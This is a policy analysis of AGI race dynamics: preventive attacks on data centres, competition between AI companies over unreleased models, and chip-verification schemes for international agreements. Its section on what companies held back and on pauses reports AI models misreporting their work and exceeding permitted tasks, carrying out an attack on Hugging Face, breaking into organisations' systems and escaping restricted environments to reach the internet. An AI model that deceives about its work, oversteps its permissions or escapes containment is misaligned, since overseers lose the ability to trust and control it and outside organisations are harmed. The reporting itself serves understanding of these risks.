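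A RAND game-theoretic study of the AGI race found that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races because it fears the other will. They could also cooperate if they thought the dangers of racing outweighed the benefits of arriving first.

The Lowy Institute's argument is strongest when neither side can stop the other. MAIM is meant to change that, since a government has less reason to race if it expects its project to be sabotaged before it can win. But the threat of sabotage could also lead a determined government to work faster and more secretly, depending largely on how much it expected a lead to be worth.

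### How much would a lead be worth?

Fearon, a political scientist whose earlier work Powell builds on, doubts that AGI would allow a state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To do that safely, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons or stop them from reaching its own cities. It could never rehearse the whole operation, and it could lose several cities if it failed even once. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. Fearon does not think even a very intelligent machine could overcome every such countermeasure, because it would lack much of the information it needed.

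Fearon gives North Korea as an example. Its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States or China, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if AI made the American economy several times larger, North Korea could still threaten to destroy cities. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if the other has much stronger conventional forces.

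In Powell's model, nuclear weapons reduce Δ, since a technological lead helps a state less in winning a war of conquest. They also raise *d*, since a nuclear war would destroy much of what the two sides were fighting over. Both effects make preventive war less attractive. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI may become poorer and less influential than its rival without fearing for its survival.

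But a government acts on what it believes, and it may believe that AI could neutralise its nuclear forces. Mueller thinks expectations about AGI matter more to stability than the actual pace of progress. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to advise the American government on how to respond to an AGI breakthrough. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required officials to bypass usual government procedures.

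RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") suggests that not knowing what AGI can do might make the pressure to attack especially strong. But that uncertainty might equally discourage leaders from taking a great risk to prevent a danger they could not measure.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

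RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) have examined the question most directly, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

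In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the four factors that leaders would consider, according to the study's later version: the kind of shift in power they expect, how well an attack would work, how much it would cost, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The study finds the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

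The finding about monopolies is consistent with Powell's model of states in decline, because a state with a monopoly is in decline if a rival is about to end that monopoly. Such a state would know that AGI was possible and what it could do, whereas a follower would have to rely on forecasts. The state with the monopoly might also have better means of attack.

The weaker side may have options other than attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first if it expected to copy their methods and make better use of them. It would then want to spy on the companies and have little reason to disrupt them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control a private company's AGI.

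Clark warns that government advisers who persuade leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may also make those leaders more willing to attack. But he thinks most people would object to keeping leaders uninformed. He considers the danger smaller if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because a state that is behind could then expect to catch up.

At least one analyst has argued that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres, possibly in advance, if China seemed close to reaching AGI first. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The bombing shows that a government at war may regard ordinary commercial data centres as legitimate targets, but it is weak evidence that a state would start a war over AI, because the conflict was already under way.

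### What would an attack on compute achieve?

Powell's model assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently, but an attack on data centres would leave the rival with its scientists, its methods and the ability to rebuild. A quantitative model published in July 2026 estimates how much time such an attack would gain.

The model starts with the effective compute needed to train an AI of a given ability. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. The researcher combined a forecast of each country's chips with a model of how quickly AI software improves, then removed some of the chips and calculated how much later the country would reach the same level. The researcher varied the share of compute lost, whether the attacks continued, whether the supply of new chips also fell, and whether the government pooled the compute that survived.

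Overall, the researcher estimates that an attack would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of no more than three years. The longer delays required a sustained campaign that stopped the country from replacing what it had lost.

A single attack on existing data centres would gain little time because compute is growing quickly. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and would have 330 a year later, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth. An attack destroys 90 units, but the 230 new ones arrive on schedule. The country then has 240 units at the end of the year, more than twice as many as before the attack, and is about three months behind where it would otherwise have been.

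Pooling the chips that remain after an attack could recover even more of the loss. The government might take control of nine-tenths of them and give them to the leading developer for research. In one of the model's more severe scenarios, this nearly cancelled the effect of the attack. In some of the milder ones, the leading developer ended up better off than if nobody had attacked.

A country's leading developer could have more compute for research after an attack that destroyed most of the country's compute, because it normally uses so little of that compute for research. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 12 per cent of the compute in the United States and used about half of that for research. In a country with 100 units of compute, that would be 6 units. If an attack destroyed 80 units and the developer received nine-tenths of the remaining 20, it would have 18 for research, three times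 as many as before.

Pooling a country's compute would badly hurt its economy, since other companies and their customers would lose the chips they relied on. Some of the pooled chips would also lack the fast connections needed for a large training run. A government could pool compute without waiting for an attack, but an attack would make the decision much easier to justify.

The results depend on several uncertain assumptions. The model assumes that the country under attack keeps racing and that someone continues to pay for new data centres, although private investors might well refuse. It also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up its own development, so that better software makes up for missing chips. If that did not happen, the same attack could cause a longer delay. The model covers only attacks on compute and its supply, and it cannot predict whether a government would give up its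 project after an attack.

A delay of a few years could still seem worthwhile to a frightened government. If it expects to lose 10 units of value a year once its rival gains a lead, a two-year delay would save it at most 20. If the attack had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that would destroy 1,000 units, the expected loss from war would be 50, so attacking would be a mistake. But if the government expected to lose 100 a year to the rival's lead, the delay would save up to 200, and the same attack would look worthwhile. Beliefs about the value of a lead can therefore matter more than large differences in the length of the delay.

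An early attack would do more damage because the rival would have more of its compute still to acquire, but the evidence that its AI was dangerous would be weakest then. By the time the evidence was convincing, the rival would already have much of the compute it needed.

China might have more reason to attack than the United States but be less able to do so. Under the model's assumptions, China's share of the world's compute falls to about 9 per cent by the time of an attack, which leaves it far behind. But American compute is spread over many more sites, which would be harder for China's forces to reach than China's sites would be for American forces. China also gets some of its chips from the same suppliers as the United States, so disrupting the American supply would harm both countries.

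The attacker might not be able to use the time it gained well. Its rival would probably move its AI work into secret, heavily protected sites under military control, and would care less about safety than about preventing another attack. An attack meant to allow more time for safety research or an agreement could make both harder.

### Weights survive but data centres do not

An attack would affect the weights and compute in an AI reserve very differently. A single surviving copy of the weights would preserve the model. An enemy with an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each copy would have a 35 per cent chance of destroying them all if there were ten, and a 0.5 per cent chance if there were fifty. In Ford's analysis of weapons factories, by contrast, a state could lose its ability to rebuild if any essential step failed to survive.

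Large data centres are more like those factories because they are hard to hide, cannot move and depend on outside power. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state can't defend a data centre above ground against modern missiles. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be harder still. Even then, hackers or disloyal employees could disable it.

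| Reserve | Can an enemy find it? | What must survive an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on submarines | not reliably | one submarine and its missiles |
| Factories for rebuilding warheads | probably | every essential step of production |
| Stored model weights | probably not every copy | one copy |
| Large data centres | yes | enough chips, power and cooling for the task |

Weights are useless without compute, but running a model may take only a small fraction of what its owner had before an attack. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100 equivalents. By the earlier calculation, that might run 14,000 copies of a large model after allowing for memory limits. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of a developer's compute could therefore leave the developer able to run thousands of copies of its best model, but make it very hard to train a better one.

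A state that fears a rival's AI model has more reason to attack before the model is finished than after. Once the rival has trained and copied the model, an attack can limit how many copies it runs but probably cannot eliminate them all. Even an unfinished model might survive, because developers normally save copies during training and could resume the work elsewhere. To prevent the model from existing, the attacker would have to act early, when it knew least about what the model could do.

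A finished model could calm a crisis if its owner needed only a few chips to run it. The owner would not have to launch a cyberattack at the first alarm, for example, because it could probably still launch one after losing its largest data centres. The model would resemble a missile on a submarine in this respect, but it would be a less reliable deterrent because the enemy might have fixed the software flaws that the cyberattack relied on.

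A plan that needed millions of copies, such as a rapid programme of weapons research, would be much more fragile. The state pursuing it would have to use its large data centres before an enemy destroyed them, and the enemy would have to destroy them before the research produced a weapon. Each side could therefore fear that the other would act first, as in Schelling's account of a race to rebuild nuclear weapons. The danger would be smaller between states that already had survivable nuclear forces, because destroying the data centres would not disarm the other side. A country without such forces, or one that hosted another country's data centres, would have less protection.

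### Should states protect their data centres?

MAIM's proponents and RAND's analysts give opposite advice about this vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI projects to remain vulnerable, so that no state can safely pursue a monopoly. The later RAND study that Clark quotes recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", which would make an attack less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and they put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes resilience, mutual restraint and reassurance as alternatives to threats of preventive war.

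Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot fully protect its AI industry and also leave it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. The nuclear comparison doesn't settle whether protection or reassurance matters more. A submarine protects weapons that deter an attack by threatening retaliation, whereas a fortified data centre could protect the project that rivals fear, and so help its owner gain a decisive advantage. That makes the data centre more like a missile defence, which can alarm other states even if it reassures its owner.

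The form of protection may matter more than the amount. A single underground complex would take a state years to build, and rivals would know roughly when it would become too difficult to attack. They could then face a deadline like the one Germany saw in Russian rearmament before 1914. Dispersing ordinary data centres would make an attack less rewarding without creating such an obvious deadline. It would also make a secret training run harder to find, so the state would need to offer its rivals some other way to check what it was doing.

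## Do unreleased models and spare compute destabilise competition between companies?

Private companies own most of the models and chips that governments worry about, and they compete with each other. A developer with a strong unreleased model could launch it without warning and take its rivals' customers, or use it privately to speed up its own research. Its rivals can respond by releasing their own models early, with less testing, which is the nearest thing companies have to a military first strike. They can also buy more chips, as states buy weapons in an arms race.

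### What changes when the rivals are companies

Two companies in the same country answer to a government that can enforce rules on both, while two great powers do not. Companies also rent spare compute to rivals, as xAI agreed to do when it offered Colossus 1 to Anthropic, whereas no government would lease spare warheads to a rival.

Being overtaken usually harms a company less than it would harm a state. A company that loses customers for six months can win them back with a better model. In Jervis's terms, it is closer to Britain, which could safely wait for evidence, than to Austria. This may not hold if the company urgently needs new investment, or if its rival's hidden model speeds up AI research enough to make the rival's lead permanent.

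Companies also find it harder than governments to keep secrets. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. Few governments have that many sources inside a rival's weapons programme. But these sources were anonymous, and a competitor cannot tell from "far more powerful" what a model can do or when it might launch.

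### Does it help to know what a rival has?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how much safety developers would sacrifice to finish first. Each developer has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so the one with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A developer that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) built on this model.

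Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win by choosing precautions just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. It then expects about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it loses, so it will try if *es* is greater than Δ. To prevent this, the leader can take precautions of only

*s* = Δ/*e*,

or full precautions if its lead is at least *e*. The closest races are therefore the most dangerous.

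If each developer knows only its own capability, it has to guess how close the race is. When *e* is 1, meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster, its best level of precaution is half its capability. A leader with a capability of 0.8 would choose 0.4, leaving a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The table shows how that changes if both developers learn each other's capability.

| Follower's capability | Chance of disaster if both know |
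|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 40% |

Developers knowing how far apart they are raises the risk when the race is close and lowers it when the leader is far ahead. Averaged over all possible pairs of developers, the effect is mixed.

| Maximum capability and *e* | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 and 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
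| 1 and 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes the race more dangerous. In these examples, most of the added risk comes from developers learning their own capability, which real companies can hardly avoid. If they also learn their rival's capability, the average risk can rise, fall or stay the same.

In that model, developers choose once and cannot react to what they see. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can keep adjusting their speed in response to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than AI can. If the best AI model gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can either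 "pace", keeping their models level with safety research, or race ahead of it.

When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high enough, a company does better by slowing down, even against a rival that always races. In between, the companies can either keep racing or both stay slow, depending on what each expects of the other. They can both stay slow because a company that sped up would provoke its rival into racing too.

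Hidden models weaken that threat. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if outsiders see a model only when its owner deploys it, after a fixed delay. A company that speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices. The table applies their formula to an example in which a year of full-speed development raises a company's profit by 82 per cent and cuts its rival's by 33 per cent. Safety research moves at half that speed, and companies discount future profits at 30 per cent a year.

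| Yearly chance of disaster once AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| below about 10% | pacing cannot last |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 14% | 15 months |
| 18% | nearly 3 years |
| 26% or more | any delay |

Shorter delays make pacing possible but don't guarantee it, because both companies might race anyway. The analysis also assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner deploys it. If companies can use hidden models to speed up their research, the table understates the value of secrecy to them.

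The two models have different implications for disclosure because they address different situations. In a close race that nobody can stop, a company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. If companies can slow down, seeing each other's progress lets each check that the other has done so.

### What the companies held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

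When OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the *base model*, which is the result of the expensive first stage of training. In that stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, before developers train it to behave in particular ways. OpenAI planned to make later GPT-6 models from the same base model, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* ("OpenAI cancelled the launch of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra"). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. That is long enough for several weeks of further training on that base model, but the date does not prove that OpenAI made GPT-6.2 this way.

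OpenAI also has an unreleased model that helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year. After upgrading to a stronger model, it began to get answers to long-standing questions one after another. Anthropic has a research version of Claude that is not on sale, and Mills reports that one of the company's mathematicians used it for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

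Companies are holding these models back only from sale. They already use them for research and could give them other internal work without further preparation. Selling them safely is much harder, and some employees told Mills that the strongest models should never go on sale. But a company that was losing customers could lower its safety standards and release one, so its rivals cannot be sure how long the model will stay off the market.

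Some people at both companies have discussed keeping all future leading models for internal use. That would remove the danger of a hasty launch, but it would also deprive competitors of the evidence they get from testing each other's products. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it would be like an endless delay before disclosure. Keeping a model internal also "doesn't make it safe," as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Unreleased OpenAI models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

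### The pauses

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by slowing its own work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its leading models and moved resources to safety. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, describes a narrower pause, in which the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

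That summer, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its spokesperson said that, to improve security, it had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model.

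OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally with software tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws and ways out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed these and restarted training on 1 October.

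| Pause | Other activity around that time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| OpenAI, two weeks in August | began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | released two cheaper GPT-6 models on 22 September |

OpenAI said its September pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved for separate reasons eight days after the pause began. Neither company stopped serving customers.

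These pauses were too short to show whether a company would hold back while a rival overtook it. At the recent pace, the best models' scores on Epoch AI's index rise by about half a point in 11 days. The world's stock of AI compute grows by less than 4 per cent in that time, so almost no overhang could build up.

The September pause does show that a company can resume training weeks before it announces the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. A competitor that stopped when OpenAI did and waited for the announcement before restarting would have been paused for three times as long.

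### What rivals said and did

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. To apply that rule, Anthropic has to estimate how good its competitors' unreleased models are. If two companies had the same rule and each suspected the other of being close behind, neither would pause.

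On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry should slow development together so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first.

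OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. That commitment is useful on its own in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because an evaluator who can report on unreleased models shortens the time a company can advance in secret. But neither company had promised to develop models more slowly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also expressed support, but on 15 September Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

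Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI released its two cheaper models the same day. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*, described OpenAI's release as a counter to Anthropic. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, wrote, "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier."

More launches followed in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, three Google models between the 10th and the 18th, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below Fable 5.1, and OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 12 launches by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year. The four companies therefore launched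 models about 2.4 times as often in those six weeks as earlier in the year, although the count weights small and large models equally.

At the same time, OpenAI began to reveal more about its unreleased work. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He also proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they could monitor AI behaviour better. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for capping the capabilities of superintelligence, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) ("This week's nine AI news stories").

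### A race, a market or restraint?

The timing of these events does not show what caused them. Launches on the same day could easily be a coincidence rather than a response. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each launched models on 10 working days picked at random between January and mid-November, the chance of at least one shared date would be about 36 per cent. OpenAI also could not have trained and tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the eight days after Fable 5.2 appeared, so at most it could have changed the launch date of a model that was nearly ready.

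The known pauses look like each company's response to its own accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused after their models had broken out of tests or training, and neither is known to have paused because the other had. Altman's promise to admit evaluators, made in response to Anthropic's, is better evidence of mutual restraint, as is OpenAI's decision to publish its internal pretraining metrics. However, no comparable figures from other developers were available when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* appeared.

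In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra six days after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, despite a strong commercial reason to release its best model. This suggests that safety problems, and the harm a bad launch could do to its business, outweighed the pressure to respond, so the episode is poorly described as a race to activate reserves. The November launches, with their matching prices, look mostly like ordinary commercial competition. But companies can choose when to release a finished model, so these launches could also have been partly an activation of reserves.

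Internal records could separate these explanations better than launch dates can.

| If this were mainly | Launch dates would | Safety testing after a rival's launch would | During a rival's pause, chips would |
|---|---|---|---|
| a race to activate reserves | move forward when a rival launched | become shorter | move to training |
| ordinary competition | depend mostly on products and demand | stay about the same | follow customer demand |
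| mutual restraint | move back when a rival held back | stay the same or become longer | stay out of large training runs |

The most useful records would show when a model finished training, when its developer set or changed the launch date, and how long safety testing lasted. Records of what executives believed about their competitors' unreleased models would help too. To study the pauses, researchers would need to know how each company used its chips each day, because a company that stopped a training run might have used them for safety research or for experiments that improved the next run.

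Published perplexity figures would help with only part of this. They cover the base model, so they miss much of what later training adds, and they are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its score per token look better. If an OpenAI model scored 0.76 and an equally good Anthropic model used 30 per cent more tokens for the same text, the Anthropic model would score about 0.58. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at about 0.7, so OpenAI might wrongly conclude from those figures that Anthropic had secretly passed that point.

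## Which limits and inspections would lengthen the warning time?

Test scores are a poor basis for trust between rivals, so most proposals for international agreements on AI focus on chips, which are expensive, specialised and countable. Under the timing test, a measure can help by slowing breakout, revealing it sooner or speeding up the response. Several proposed measures improve one of these but worsen another.

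### Making breakout slower

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has written most about the first approach. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest dismantling the AI chip industry as one way to lengthen breakout time, but they don't specify how long that time would need to be.

MIRI researchers later drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that if states scrapped their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against proposing this because people could no longer use existing AI models, and accepted a shorter breakout time.

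Scrapping chips helps only if other states can respond to a breakout without rebuilding their own. The two rivals in the earlier example had a margin of 1 month. If scrapping the chips adds nine years to both the breakout time and the response time, the margin is still 1 month. If the other state can still respond as quickly as before, through sanctions or sabotage, the margin grows to nine years and 1 month.

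The MIRI draft limits the total operations used in a training run rather than scrapping chips. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and doesn't restrict smaller ones. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about five times that many operations. Anyone with more than 16 H100 equivalents in one place (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

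The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach these thresholds if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical peak.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| 1,600 | 2 hours | 9 days |
| 10,000 | 21 minutes | 35 hours |

Better algorithms would weaken the limit every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years, 16 chips could reach in about five weeks an ability that would have taken them two and a half years at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research on more capable AI. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistle-blowers, which is feasible if, as the draft supposes, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.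 Scher and colleagues say that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. The restrictions would also be hard to enforce if AI systems did the research.

A cap on the production of new chips would stop the response window from shrinking in the way Gan's model describes. Enforcing it would also be easier than searching for old chips, because production depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could halt production if they had to, but only two of the eight proposed AI agreements they compare include a production cap.

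Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand to keep some unmonitored capability. A government that wants a cap therefore has a reason to start counting chips well before proposing it.

### Deleting models

Rivals could also agree to delete their strongest models and go back to weaker ones. If every copy were deleted, a state that wanted the capability back would have to train the model again, which would add months to its breakout time.

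Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on one cheap disk. During training, developers spread many copies of a model across their chips. Someone may have taken a copy before inspectors arrived, and a developer could extract the weights from its own secure hardware more easily than an outside thief could. Inspectors would have as much trouble finding every copy as an attacker would, and an honest owner could not prove that the inspectors had found them all.

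An agreement to delete model weights would hurt an honest state most. If retraining takes four months, a state that complied would need that long to recover its model, while a state that kept a copy would only need to load the file. Deletion could therefore lengthen the honest state's response time without lengthening the cheater's breakout time.

Inspectors could look for the chips that run a forbidden model rather than for its weights. But Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. MIRI's researchers therefore want governments to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. This is good advice for future models, but it does little about the ones that companies already hold.

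A milder proposal is *unlearning*, or training a model to lose its knowledge of a dangerous field. Inspectors could repeat part of the training to check that it happened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this needs one to five more years of work and judges current techniques insufficient. Fine-tuning might restore the lost knowledge, and the owner would still have to prove that it had deleted the original weights.

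### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide chip monitoring into three tasks: making sure known chips are used within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.

Using public information, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but it could identify the building for only 15 per cent. Governments could do better with customs records and spies. Plan A assumes that they could trace 98.5 per cent of chips, which would still leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million untraced.

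According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site of that size could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in a day and a half. Small sites also employ fewer people who might reveal what they are doing. Satellites would be much more useful for an agreement that only banned runs needing hundreds of thousands of chips, so governments have to choose between a strict limit and one they can check from a distance.

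In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a registry of chips, starting with a census based on chip makers' sales records. Inspectors would then visit owners at random to check that they still had their chips and had not assembled them into an undeclared cluster. Similar checks would cover data centres, chip factories and the machines inside them.

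Random checks work well even on large stocks. If 1 per cent of registered chips had gone missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the registry listed a hundred thousand chips or 20 million. But the checks can't find chips that were never registered, and Barnett expects states to resist registering chips at secret military sites. An owner might also claim that missing chips had been lost in transit. To deal with such claims, Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, so that the authorities could disable missing chips by refusing to renew their licences.

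### Checking what known chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a forbidden model. Power use and network traffic give some evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognised AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy. But the operators in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator that disguises its work.

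Inspectors can check more closely using training records. A developer saves its model at intervals, along with the data it used in between. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats that stretch of training and compares the result with the next saved version. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes this method as needing little computation but giving only statistical assurance. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger assurance but take a lot of computation. Secure processors are fast, but the inspector has to trust the company that made them.

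Repeating a declared run can't rule out an undeclared one, so inspectors also have to check what the chips did the rest of the time. A site with 10,000 H100s has a million chip-days in 100 days. If the declared work accounts for 90 per cent of them, the other 100,000 would be enough, on the same assumptions as before, for a run almost seven times the MIRI draft's limit.

If no other method gives enough assurance, the owner can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort. The owner would lose all the income from those chips, so governments have a strong economic reason to develop better methods.

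### A reserve for responding

States could also agree to let each side keep a matching reserve that it could restart at once. This resembles the mobilisation base that Kahn thought would make cheating unprofitable. In Gan's model, a faster restart makes an agreement last longer.

But the same reserve could also be used for a breakout. In the timing example, the margin stayed at 1 month when both sides were readier to act. It would rise to 3 months only if the reserves sped up a response without speeding up a first move.

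A lock on the reserve chips might achieve that. The chips would need a code from a joint inspectorate, which would release it to the victim after confirming a violation. The cheat would be unable to use its own reserve. But it would do everything it could to delay the inspectorate's finding, and both sides would have to believe that neither could break the lock.

A simpler way for governments to respond faster is to settle some arguments in advance. In an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement whose members decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. Officials with evidence of a violation would then spend less time debating what to do, though they could still disagree about the evidence.

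### Chips that enforce rules

Some researchers want to build part of the inspection into the chips. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, would put the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors every instruction and all the data going in or out.

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that could use this technology. Under a verification-only agreement, owners could run whatever they liked, and the second processor would produce evidence of what the chip had done. Other states would retaliate if that evidence was missing or showed a violation. Under a rule-enforcing agreement, the chip would block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size that had not passed safety tests. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the member states, so no state acting alone could lift the limits on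 its chips.

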